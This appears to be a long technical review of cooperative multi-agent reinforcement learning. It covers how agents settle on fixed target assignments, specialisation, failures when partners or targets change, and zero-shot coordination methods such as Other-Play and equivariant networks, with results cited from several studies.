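*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that agents may not learn to infer what their partners will do, even when they could. Four agents with separate networks played a game in which each chose an action and predicted the others' actions. The team reward depended on how many predictions were correct. Each agent could see its two neighbours' previous actions.

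Networks with memory scored 9.97 on average, but blind agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it. The agents had settled on fixed patterns of action, which made them so easy to predict that they hardly needed to observe each other. When scripted agents replaced two members of a trained team, the score of the networks with memory fell to 4.80.

The researchers then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners from the start. These partners repeated a cycle of actions but began each episode at a random point in it, so a prearranged answer would not work. This time the networks with memory learned to identify the cycle and predict the partners' next actions. Networks without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

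The same kind of network can learn either a fixed convention or a response to its partner, depending on what the training task rewards. The prediction game makes conventions unusually attractive because an agent can choose its actions purely to be predictable. In a landmark task, a fixed choice makes agents travel farther. But if the penalty for the extra distance is small compared with the penalty for a collision or an uncovered target, agents have a similar incentive to follow a convention.

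### When different behaviour pays

So far a fixed division has looked like an easy compromise, but there are tasks in which specialisation is the best strategy. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which team rewards favour agents that behave differently. In their model, each agent divides its effort among several tasks. One function combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the task scores into the team reward. They then compare the best possible team with the best team whose members all divide their effort identically:

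ΔR = R_het − R_hom

Whether agents do better by behaving differently from one another depends mainly on whether a task's score rises when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. If it does, they generally do better, unless the best plan for all of them to follow puts all their effort into one task. If spreading the effort evenly is at least as good, behaving differently brings no gain.

In a coverage task, one agent is enough to cover a target, so each target's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it. Every target matters, so the team reward is the lowest of these scores. With two targets and effort that can be split, identical agents score at most ½, while agents that specialise in different targets score 1. In a convergence task, the gain from specialising is zero. The 2018 landmark reward also favours different behaviour, since only the nearest agent to each landmark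 counts.

Amir and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a simulation in which agents navigated to several goals. Separate networks had an advantage only when each goal needed just one agent and the reward was the lowest or average score across goals. That advantage disappeared once agents with identical networks could sense each other well enough to behave differently without separate weights.

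This theory explains why agents should go to different targets within an episode, but not why the same agent should take the same target in every episode, since a team that divides the targets by distance gets the same benefit.

### Useful roles

Keeping the same role from one episode to the next is easier to justify when the jobs themselves differ. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied this in Overcooked, where two agents can either make soups independently or divide the work, for example with one filling the pot and the other serving. They predicted that agents would specialise when bottlenecks prevented them from working in parallel. For two agents, the expected speed-up from working independently is

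S = 1 / Σ_i (f_i / s_i)

where f_i is the fraction of the work in subtask i, and s_i is 2 if both agents can do the subtask at once and 1 if they cannot. If half the work has to go through a bottleneck, S is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33 instead of 2.

The specialisation score runs from 0, when both agents perform the same mix of actions, to 1, when their actions do not overlap. Across 3,200 kitchens, agents specialised more when S was low, with a correlation of −0.49. In a smaller experiment on kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.67. Adding a second pot reduced average specialisation from 0.68 to 0.28.

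Other recent results also concern roles that differ in content:

- In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), populations of learners that specialised in different prediction methods outperformed uniform ones by 26.5%, because different methods suited different conditions.
- *AgentGroupChat-V2* (2025) gave language-model agents either specialised roles or the same general role. Going from two agents to five raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 53.5% with specialised roles, but lowered it from 34.5% to 31.5% with the general one.
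- *Avalon-M1* (2026) used a collective reward to train one policy to assign copies of itself to roles. In software tasks, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while leading and checking roles rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points.

None of these gains is evidence for favourite targets. Going to landmark 1 takes no skill beyond those needed for landmark 2, so an agent gains no expertise by always going there. *Avalon-M1* also shows that a division of labour need not be tied to particular agents, since copies of the same policy fill all the roles.

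A lasting division can also do little to help the team. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained small language models, each with its own adjustable weights, on several games. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, seven agents split into three eaters, three cleaners and one helper that barely moved. In an Overcooked kitchen where both agents could reach everything, the reward was high, but one agent used about 69% of its choices to load onions while the other waited 72% of the time.

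Mieczkowski and colleagues found that agents sometimes specialise even when it lowers the reward. They added empty space to a kitchen without changing the best strategy. For a three-onion soup, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest layout to 0.75 in the largest, and the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The best strategy was for both agents to do every job, but they seldom learned it in the larger kitchens. When the agents could not enter the added space, the reward still tended to fall, but specialisation showed no reliable trend. For a one-onion soup, kitchen size had no reliable effect on the reward.

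The researchers think specialising simplifies learning when there is more to explore, because each agent has fewer routes and actions to master. Favourite landmarks may also make learning easier, since each agent learns the route to one landmark instead of a rule for choosing among three.

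## What happens when the favourite is taken or removed

A fixed division of targets works as long as the team and the targets stay as they were in training. It can fail when a partner occupies an agent's favourite, when the favourite is missing, or when a partner that covered another target is gone. The agent receives different information in each case, and the best response differs too.

### What the agent observes

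Agent 3 in the 2018 preference table is the clearest example, since it was at landmark 3 in 99% of the counted episodes. If a partner takes landmark 3, agent 3 still receives its usual 14 numbers, which show the partner moving to the landmark and staying there. Agent 3 therefore has the information it needs to go elsewhere, but it lacks practice at doing so because its partners almost never took landmark 3. It will probably head there anyway, bump into the partner and leave another landmark uncovered.

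If landmark 3 doesn't exist, the network still takes 14 numbers as input, so the designer has to put something in the two places for that landmark. The designer could, for example, enter two zeros or copy landmark 1's coordinates, neither of which occurred in training. Because the inputs are relative positions, two zeros mean that the landmark is exactly where the agent is, and an agent that has learned to stop at landmark 3 might not move. Copying landmark 1's coordinates might instead send the agent to landmark 1.

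Removing an agent's favourite landmark doesn't necessarily hurt the team. With three agents and two landmarks, one agent is spare. If each agent always covers its own favourite, the spare agent is the one whose landmark is gone, and the other two can carry on as before. The team has a problem if it also loses an agent with a different favourite. Without agent 1 and landmark 3, for example, agent 3 would have to cover landmark 1.

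When only a partner is lost, the remaining agents may see it standing still, see it moving at random or not see it at all. In the landmark task, two remaining agents cannot cover three landmarks, but staying at their favourites is often the best they can do. Ignoring travel and collisions, their lowest possible penalty is the shortest of the three distances between landmarks. Agents that stay at landmarks 2 and 3 achieve it unless those two are the closest pair, which happens in one third of episodes if the landmarks are placed at random.

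But if a target needs only one visit, like a button or a sensor, the surviving agent should go on to its missing partner's target, which it never had to do in training.

### One trained agent with two fixed-target partners

To test what happens when the favourite is taken, Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent in a team with two scripted partners, each of which went straight to its own fixed landmark in every episode. They called these partners "Sheldon" agents, after a character in *The Big Bang Theory* who insists on sitting in the same spot. This left one landmark free, and the team could succeed only if the trained agent covered it.

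Three agents and three possible free landmarks give nine pairings, and each test lasted 4,000 episodes. For the training run in the preference table, these are the shares of episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks:

| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

Every agent did best when its favourite was free. Those three pairings averaged about 73% (65%, 75% and 78%), while the other six averaged about 14% (42%, 3%, 28%, 2%, 5% and 2%). All nine averaged 33%, compared with 48% when the three agents played with their original partners.

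The success rate averaged 14%, but it was much higher when the original team had sometimes used the alternative landmark. Agents 1 and 2 had sometimes exchanged landmarks in the original team, and they succeeded in 42% and 28% of episodes when they had to take each other's favourite. The other four pairings of agent and landmark had hardly ever occurred in the original team's successes, and agents succeeded in only 2–5% of those episodes.

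The preference table left open whether agents 1 and 2 both had favourites. Fixing the partners' behaviour shows that each had a preference of its own, though agent 1's was weaker. Agent 1 did better with landmark 1 free than with landmark 2 free (65% against 42%), and agent 2 did better with landmark 2 free (75% against 28%).

The rows also show that the agents responded little to their partners. An agent that ignored its partners would end up at no more than one landmark per episode, so its three success rates could not add up to more than 100%, apart from rare episodes in which landmarks nearly coincide. For an agent that always found the free landmark, the rates would total 300%. The totals are 110% for agent 1, 105% for agent 2 and 85% for agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 probably responded a little, although a partner on a landmark can also physically push another agent away. Agent 3's total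 is consistent with no response.

Unfamiliar partner movement cannot explain most of the failures. Fixed-target partners may also move differently from trained ones, which could have confused the agents, but the average success rate with the same kind of partner was 73% when the favourite was free.

### Why a free favourite raises success above 48%

The original team succeeded only if all three agents did their part. If their failures were independent and equally common, each agent would need to succeed about 78% of the time for the team to succeed 48% of the time, since 0.78³ ≈ 0.47. The fixed-target partners always reach their landmarks, so only the trained agent can fail, and the expected success rate when its favourite is free would be about 78%. The three observed rates are 65%, 75% and 78%.

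For the same reason, 48% is a lenient standard for the other pairings. An agent equally good at reaching every landmark should do clearly better than that with such reliable partners.

Matiisen and colleagues argue that testing every pair of reserved landmarks covers practically all reasonable partner behaviour. The tests cover every pair of landmarks where two partners might end up, but they leave out partners that change direction, wait to see where others are going or give way. An agent might respond differently to such partners.

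### Three changes to training

Matiisen and colleagues also tried three ways to make agents less dependent on their partners' habits. In the shuffle scheme, they changed the order of the agents in each episode. In the shared scheme, all the agents used one network. The ensemble scheme, which Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2017, used several networks for each agent's position so that every agent would train with varied partners.

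The journal version gives average success rates for five training runs per scheme, with standard deviations. The figures for fixed-target partners combine nine pairings from each run:

| Training scheme | With trained partners | With fixed-target partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MADDPG | 55.2% ± 9.8 | 31.0% ± 29.9 |
| Shuffle | 43.0% ± 7.6 | 40.4% ± 5.5 |
| Shared | 32.8% ± 7.7 | 38.0% ± 5.3 |
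| Ensemble | 60.8% ± 4.8 | 29.5% ± 32.4 |

With shuffling, an agent can no longer tell its partners apart by their place in the list, so it has to rely more on their positions. Agents can still have favourites, though. If three agents with separate networks always went to landmarks 1, 2 and 3 respectively, they would cover all three whatever order their partners were listed in. This may be why weak preferences remained in the shuffled teams.

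Shuffling raised the average success rate with fixed-target partners by about nine points and greatly reduced the variation between pairings. The increase just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044), but the test treated the 45 results for each scheme as independent observations when they came from only five training runs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Shuffling lowered the success rate with trained partners by 12 points, although this difference was not statistically significant with only five runs per scheme (p = 0.087).

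The similar success rates with both kinds of partner make the shuffled agents look more adaptable than they were. Fixed-target partners never fail, so a team success rate of 40.4% means that the trained agent did its part only 40.4% of the time. In the trained team, each agent had to do its part about 75% of the time for a 43% success rate, again assuming independent failures. The three trained agents can all adjust to one another and succeed with any of the six assignments, whereas an agent with two fixed-target partners has only one correct landmark.

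An agent that ignored its partners could average at most 33% in the fixed-partner test, or about 26% if it missed its chosen landmark as often as the original agents seem to have. Shuffled agents did better than this but were still far from reliably finding the free landmark.

In the shared scheme, an agent can assume that each partner would act as it would in the same position. No agent can have a favourite of its own, but the shared network can still favour one landmark, and then all three agents may go there. Matiisen and colleagues think this shared preference explains why the shared teams did badly together. Shared agents did somewhat better with fixed-target partners, which always cover their two landmarks. The scheme was also unstable, since some runs generalised surprisingly well and others failed to learn a good policy. With fixed-target partners, its advantage over ordinary MADDPG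 was not statistically significant (p = 0.131).

Ensembles gave each agent a variety of partner networks, but those partners still tended to go to the same landmarks. Matiisen and colleagues found that the ensembles still developed favourite landmarks. If agents 2 and 3 usually leave landmark 1 free, every network trained for agent 1 is rewarded for going there, so the networks can differ in route and timing while sharing a favourite. An agent could therefore still rely on the fixed division of landmarks, and the ensembles had the highest average with trained partners and the lowest with fixed-target partners.

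Collisions increased under every scheme. The average count rose from 0.50 to 6.29 for ordinary MADDPG and from 0.49 to 4.93 for shuffled agents. Much of the increase probably comes from fixed-target partners that do not make way for other agents. The extra collisions under ordinary MADDPG are consistent with agents repeatedly trying to reach an occupied favourite, but the study reports only average counts, not where the unsuccessful agents went.

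### When the target is missing

Matiisen and colleagues tested what agents do when a landmark is taken, but not when one is missing. Few studies have directly tested missing targets, and none seems to have removed the favourite target of a team whose preferences were already known.

One obstacle is that ordinary networks only accept inputs of a fixed length. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) introduces a network that handles different numbers of agents and landmarks. After training it with four of each, the researchers tested it with two, three, five and six agents without retraining. They could not test standard MAPPO this way because its networks have a fixed size.

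*Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) describes an earlier network of this kind, trained with teams of five communicating agents. In a coverage task, it succeeded in 98–99% of episodes with five agents, 93–99% with four and 84–89% with two, depending on how freely the agents could communicate. The number of landmarks presumably fell with the team, because two agents could not have covered five. When the agents had to get into formation or form a line, success with two agents fell to 0–1%. The study did not measure favourites, but its results indicate that coverage can survive the removal of agents and targets together, at least when the agents share an architecture built for changing numbers.

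Experiments with single agents show more directly what can happen when a learned target moves or disappears. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to follow a cue that always accompanied the reward, much as agent 3 had learned to follow the third position in a list. The mistake became less common when the coin's position varied more in training.

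Which cue an agent learns can be arbitrary. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent from following an object's colour to following its shape. Both cues identified the goal in training, so the reward favoured neither.

### How training history shapes the next choice

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether an agent chooses at random among the remaining targets when its usual one is missing. They trained single agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training, 96 had a second stage with another goal, and a further 190 were trained with a distractor object in the maze.

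Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and ran 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals in training. For an agent with a single goal, 253 of the pairs did not include that goal, so most of the experiment tested what an agent does without its usual target.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to score every object for each agent, so that the difference between two objects' scores predicts which one the agent will choose more often. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time. An agent that chose A over B and B over C therefore usually chose A over C, even though nothing in training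 required this.

Agents also often reached neither object. The scores included a baseline for these episodes, and on average the objects scored below it. Agents whose training goals had covered a wider range of colours and shapes went after more objects.

Earlier goals still affected an agent's choices after it learned a new one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was less drawn to crosses than one trained only on a red cross.

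Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, all features begin at 0, and the agent learns equally fast about every feature. These simplifications make the calculation easy:

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
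|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth ½ because it is red. The second stage adds the remaining ½, split equally between red and cross. The agent then values diamonds more than crosses, although its latest goal was a cross. Reversing the two stages would reverse this preference. If the goals shared no feature, each of the four features would end up at ½ in either order. Consistent with this, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order in such cases.

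The full model also allows some features to affect learning more than others. In the experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses were especially influential. Given only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.3%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%, so order had a fairly small effect overall.

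This suggests that an agent without its usual target may have a predictable second choice that depends on its training. The results for agents 1 and 2 in the fixed-partner test also suggest this, since each did much better at the landmark it had sometimes used than at the one it had almost never used. But the landmarks have no colours or shapes, so no obvious similarity would make landmark 2 a better substitute for landmark 3 than landmark 1. Brown and Young also used one kind of network, one type of task and one random seed per training history, and their agents had no partners to adapt to.

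### When a partner is gone

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested the loss of a partner. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid had 20 steps to touch two buttons. Trained with QMIX, a value-decomposition method, each agent learned to touch the button near it. In the test, one agent crashed and stayed still for the whole episode. The other touched its own button and then wandered without trying to reach the second.

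Each agent could observe only its own location, so the survivor could not know that its partner had crashed. The agents and buttons also started in the same places every time, so each agent had a good reason to take the nearer button, whereas the favourites in the landmark task were arbitrary. Neither agent had learned to do anything after finishing its own part, which is still the expected weakness of a fixed division of work.

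Zhao and colleagues fixed this by including crashes in training. Their system adjusts α, the probability that an agent crashes, according to how well the team is doing:

α_new = α + ρ(I − α)

Here I is 1 if the team's performance reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and ρ controls how quickly the crash probability changes. In the button task, ρ was 0.01, so reaching the threshold moved the crash probability 1% of the way towards 1, and missing it reduced the probability by 1%. After this training, the surviving agent touched both buttons.

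The agent still could not observe its partner's crash, but it didn't need to. It could go on to the second button after touching the first. If its partner is working normally, this does no harm because the episode ends as soon as both buttons have been touched.

A lost partner can also cause trouble by behaving strangely. In a StarCraft battle illustrated by Zhao and colleagues, one unit began to act at random, and another then stopped acting sensibly too. The second unit could still do its job, but it was receiving observations it had not encountered in training. Agents whose training included crashes avoided this problem.

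*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler, 2026) studied simulated drones that collected data from ground sensors. A drone collected a sensor's data by flying within 20 metres of it, and each sensor needed only one visit. All the drones shared one policy network, which received an identifier for each drone. When a drone failed, it disappeared from the other drones' observations.

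The researchers compared a policy trained only with teams of five drones to one trained with teams of one to eight. No drones failed during either policy's training. In the test, both policies started with five drones, and the researchers varied each drone's chance of failing at each step. As failures became more frequent, the success rate of the policy trained only with teams of five fell sharply. The policy trained with different team sizes kept a high success rate even when failures were so frequent that only one drone was left after the first step.

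In a separate comparison at low failure rates, adding failures to training did not consistently help. Policies trained with different team sizes completed at least 98.9% of missions whether or not their training included failures.

Zhao and colleagues had to include crashes in training and Lamenza and colleagues did not, probably because the surviving agents had practised different things. When a drone disappeared, the others were left in a smaller team, which was already familiar if they had trained with different team sizes. The agents in the button task always trained in pairs and could not see each other, so they had no experience of doing the whole job alone.

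The drone results do not show whether favourites caused the failures of the policy trained with five drones. The sensors' positions changed between episodes, and the part of the network that processed them did not use their order in the list, so a drone could not learn to favour a fixed slot. The policy may have performed poorly because the team sizes were unfamiliar. Each condition also had only one training run, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary between runs.

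Practising without a partner does not prepare an agent for a partner that behaves differently. In an experiment described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit several places in an order that changed between episodes. A partner that knew the order was sometimes present and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow it, remember the order and carry on alone. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the places in the worst possible order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent's observations included its rewards, so it had the information to detect the mistake.

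## Teams trained separately and their incompatible preferences

A new partner can cause failures even if it is neither misleading nor unreliable. Two separately trained teams can each cover every target, but a team drawn from both can leave some uncovered because the two training runs settled on different assignments of agents to targets.

### The odds for a mixed team

Suppose n agents have n targets, learning is equally likely to end at any of the n! assignments, and every agent then keeps to its own target. Now replace k members of one team with the corresponding members of another. The n − k original agents cover n − k targets and leave k free. The newcomers also go to k different targets, since they come from a team without overlaps, and every set of k targets is equally likely. Only one set fills the gaps, so the chance of full coverage is

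P = 1/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k targets from n.

The average share of targets covered falls much less. A given target is uncovered only if the original agents miss it, which has probability k/n, and the newcomers miss it too, which has probability (n − k)/n.

| Targets | Agents replaced | Chance of covering all targets | Average share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
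| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 81% |
| 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 75% |
| 10 | 5 | 1/252 | 75% |

If every agent comes from a different run, the chance of full coverage drops to n!/nⁿ, the limit for indistinguishable agents, which is 22% with three targets. But because agents with fixed targets don't choose again in each episode, a given mixed team always succeeds or always fails, so testing one pair of teams provides little evidence about the training method.

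The fixed-target tests of 2018 closely resemble replacing one agent in a team of three, because averaging over the three possible free landmarks has the same effect as drawing the partners' assignment at random. Ordinary MADDPG agents averaged 31.0% in these tests, close to the formula's 33%.

Researchers call a test with agents from different runs cross-play, and a test with the partners from training self-play. For two-player teams π and ρ, the cross-play score is the average of the two possible mixtures:

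XP(π, ρ) = ½[J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)]

where J is the expected reward and the superscripts give the players' positions. In the coverage game, two teams with opposite assignments score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play.

### Ten levers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask what designers should do about this if they can't coordinate their agents in advance. The designers know the task and can agree on a learning method, but they train their agents separately and can't agree on which policy the training should produce. The agents then have to cooperate at their first meeting, without time to learn about each other, which is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers meeting in traffic.

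The main illustration is a convergence task in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. The levers have no shared labels, so the strangers can only choose at random, and they match 10% of the time.

In a variant of the game, one lever pays only 0.9 for a match and the other nine pay 1. Agents trained together in self-play avoid the 0.9 lever because they can agree on one that pays 1. Each run ends at a self-play score of 1, but two runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so the average cross-play score is 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that agents trained separately could both identify, and an agent that pulls it scores 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way.

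More careful reasoning about a partner doesn't necessarily help. In k-level reasoning, a level-1 agent learns the best response to a partner acting at random, a level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. With a random partner, a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. The level-1 agent therefore picks one of the nine 1-point levers arbitrarily, and the higher levels copy its choice.

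### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes training so that an arbitrary choice no longer pays. It needs a list Φ of the task's symmetries, which in the second lever game are the permutations of the nine equal levers. Each training episode then has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Each agent observes the game through its own relabelling, so lever 1 for one agent may be lever 6 for the other.
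3. The algorithm translates each agent's action back into the game's original labels and calculates the team reward.
4. The learning method updates the agents as usual.

If both agents always pull "lever 1", they now match only when their two relabellings happen to agree. The objective is

π* = argmax_π E_{φ∼Φ} J(π¹, φ(π²))

The best policy is the one whose first player earns the highest average reward when paired with a randomly relabelled version of the second player. The formula relabels only one player and the training procedure relabels both, but they are equivalent because relabelling both players in the same way never changes the reward, so only the difference between their relabellings matters.

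Let q₁ and q₂ be the agents' probabilities of pulling the 0.9 lever. After relabelling, the rest of agent 2's probability is spread evenly over the other nine, so the Other-Play objective is

0.9q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/9

It no longer matters which of the nine levers an agent prefers. Always pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, and never pulling it earns 1/9. Never pulling it is still a local optimum, because an agent gains by switching to the 0.9 lever only if its partner pulls it more than 11% of the time. An agent that chooses evenly among all ten levers pulls it 10% of the time. Hu and colleagues report that their Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and averaged 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play over 30 seeds.

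They also prove that if both designers use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to a different learning method, and that no other pair of methods with this property achieves a higher reward. The proof assumes that the tasks have no labels designers could use to break ties in advance.

Other-Play helps less when all the targets are equal and the agents observe nothing. In the two-target coverage game, relabelling swaps the partner's targets half the time, so a partner that takes A with probability p instead takes it with probability 1 − p. On average the partner is at A half the time, and every policy earns ½. The reward no longer encourages a favourite target but doesn't discourage one, so a preference left over from the initial weights can survive.

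In the landmark task, Other-Play would give each agent its own random numbering of the landmarks in every episode. If three agents each went to the landmark at a fixed position in their own list, they would cover all the landmarks in only 2/9 of episodes. Renumbering wouldn't change the distances to the landmarks, so the agents would have a reason to choose by distance instead. Matiisen and colleagues didn't try this. Their shuffle scheme reordered the agents but kept the landmarks in the same order.

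### Hints in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, where the arbitrary choice is what a signal means rather than where to go. Players build five coloured stacks in numerical order, and each can see the other's cards but not their own. A player can use a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are scarce, so self-play teams give them extra meanings. In one pair of separately trained agents, the first used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second read it as "play your second card".

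Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. The researchers added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method. Some versions also had an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card could be played or discarded. They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs and three seeds each, and paired them with one another:

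| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered the self-play score, so the colour-specific conventions had been almost unnecessary for scoring well in self-play. But the auxiliary task alone raised the cross-play score more than Other-Play alone did. The auxiliary task does not involve relabelling, and seems to help by encouraging agents to act on what they know about the cards.

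Some arbitrary conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play can't discourage this rule because permuting the colours doesn't change it. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with those from other runs, but incompatible strategies appeared as the networks became more complex.

In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Each deck was used once with each agent, by different people. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. Players kept their points when three mistakes ended a game, instead of getting the usual score of zero.

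### Repeat or switch

Two Other-Play agents can also be incompatible because relabelling leaves more than one best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows this with a two-round game with two levers. The agents earn 1 for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different ones, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

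In the first round, both agents can only guess. If they match, both can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. Each rule guarantees a match in the second round, and neither depends on the levers' names. If the agents don't match in the first round, they have to guess again. Agents that follow the same rule earn 0.5 on average over the whole game. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after matching in the first round, and the average becomes −0.5.

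With three levers, the agents have a better way to coordinate. If they choose different levers in the first round, exactly one is left unused, and both can choose it in the second. If they choose the same lever, repeating it is the only rule that singles out one lever, since switching leaves two options. With payoffs of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, this strategy earns 1/3 on average in the first round and 1 in the second, for a total of 4/3.

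The unused lever is no better than the others at the start, but the first round makes it different in a way both agents can observe.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-Play trains an agent on relabelled experience but doesn't force it to treat equivalent situations alike. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) builds this constraint into the network. A policy is equivariant if relabelling its observation relabels its action in the same way. For example, if an agent hints "red" when it sees one red card, it must hint "blue" when it sees one blue card in an otherwise equivalent situation.

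Their "symmetrizer" can turn an existing network ψ into an equivariant one:

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} K_g⁻¹ ψ(L_g x)

L_g relabels the observation x, K_g⁻¹ translates the network's output back, and G is the set of relabellings, with |G| members. The symmetrizer runs the network on every relabelled version of x and averages the translated outputs. G has to be a mathematical group, which means among other things that applying two of its relabellings in succession gives another one in the set. Otherwise the average wouldn't treat all the relabellings alike.

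The network has to process the observation once for every relabelling, so the researchers used groups of only 5 or 10 of Hanabi's 120 colour permutations. They applied the symmetrizer to agents that had already finished training. These are the cross-play scores for the group of 10:

| Original training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
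| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The improvement for Other-Play agents suggests that relabelling during training had not made them fully equivariant. SAD agents still lost all their lives in 82% of games. Averaging can't create a good shared convention from highly arbitrary ones. In the lever game, the symmetrizer would turn an agent that always pulls one of the nine 1-point levers into one that chooses among them at random, and its cross-play score would still be 1/9. Muglich and colleagues point out that averaging very different behaviour can make a policy nearly random.

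Off-belief learning did best in this comparison without using a list of symmetries. It trains agents to interpret earlier actions as if a fixed reference policy, such as random play, had chosen them, so an action can't acquire a secret meaning. However, it needs a simulator of the game. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) also avoid the list, which they stress is computationally hard to find. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, they train all levels of a k-level hierarchy at the same time and report competitive results, although Hu and colleagues' earlier attempts with k-level reasoning had failed.

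### Quadrotors choosing locations

*Symmetry Agnostic Learning for Multi-Robot Zero-Shot Coordination* (Strawn and Ayanian, 2022) comes closest to the original problem of targets in space, with the card and lever games further from it. It uses a coverage task in which locations can differ in value, and each robot picks one and flies there without communicating. The team earns the average value of the chosen locations minus travel costs, but gets nothing if two robots pick the same one.

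Automatic Symmetry Tracking Other-Play (ASTOP) looks for ties during training by grouping joint choices according to the reward they earned. When an agent is about to try a joint choice, ASTOP draws another from the same group and combines the two, randomly picking which one supplies each robot's choice.

Suppose sending robot 1 to location 3 and robot 2 to location 5 gives a reward of 1, and so does the reverse. Mixing these choices sends both robots to the same location half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. ASTOP lowers its estimate for the whole file accordingly, and the robots learn to prefer a joint choice that has a slightly lower reward but can't fail this way.

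In simulation with two robots and four locations, self-play teams scored 1.0 in training but less than 0.6 in cross-play. ASTOP and ordinary Other-Play scored 0.8 in both settings. With three robots and six locations, self-play dropped from 1.0 to below 0.3, while ASTOP stayed above 0.7. The cross-play scores for self-play are roughly consistent with the mixing argument, by which robots from separate runs would cover two tied locations half the time and three tied locations 22% of the time.

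Strawn and Ayanian then tried the policies on small physical quadrotors:

| Robots using ASTOP | Reward, team of two | Reward, team of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.438 |
| One | 0.92 | 0.636 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.746 |
| Three | – | 0.758 |

The pair with one ASTOP robot and one self-play robot earned more than the pair with two ASTOP robots. The self-play robot presumably took one of the most valuable locations while the ASTOP robot did not compete for them. A robot that avoids ties can therefore be a good partner even for one that doesn't.

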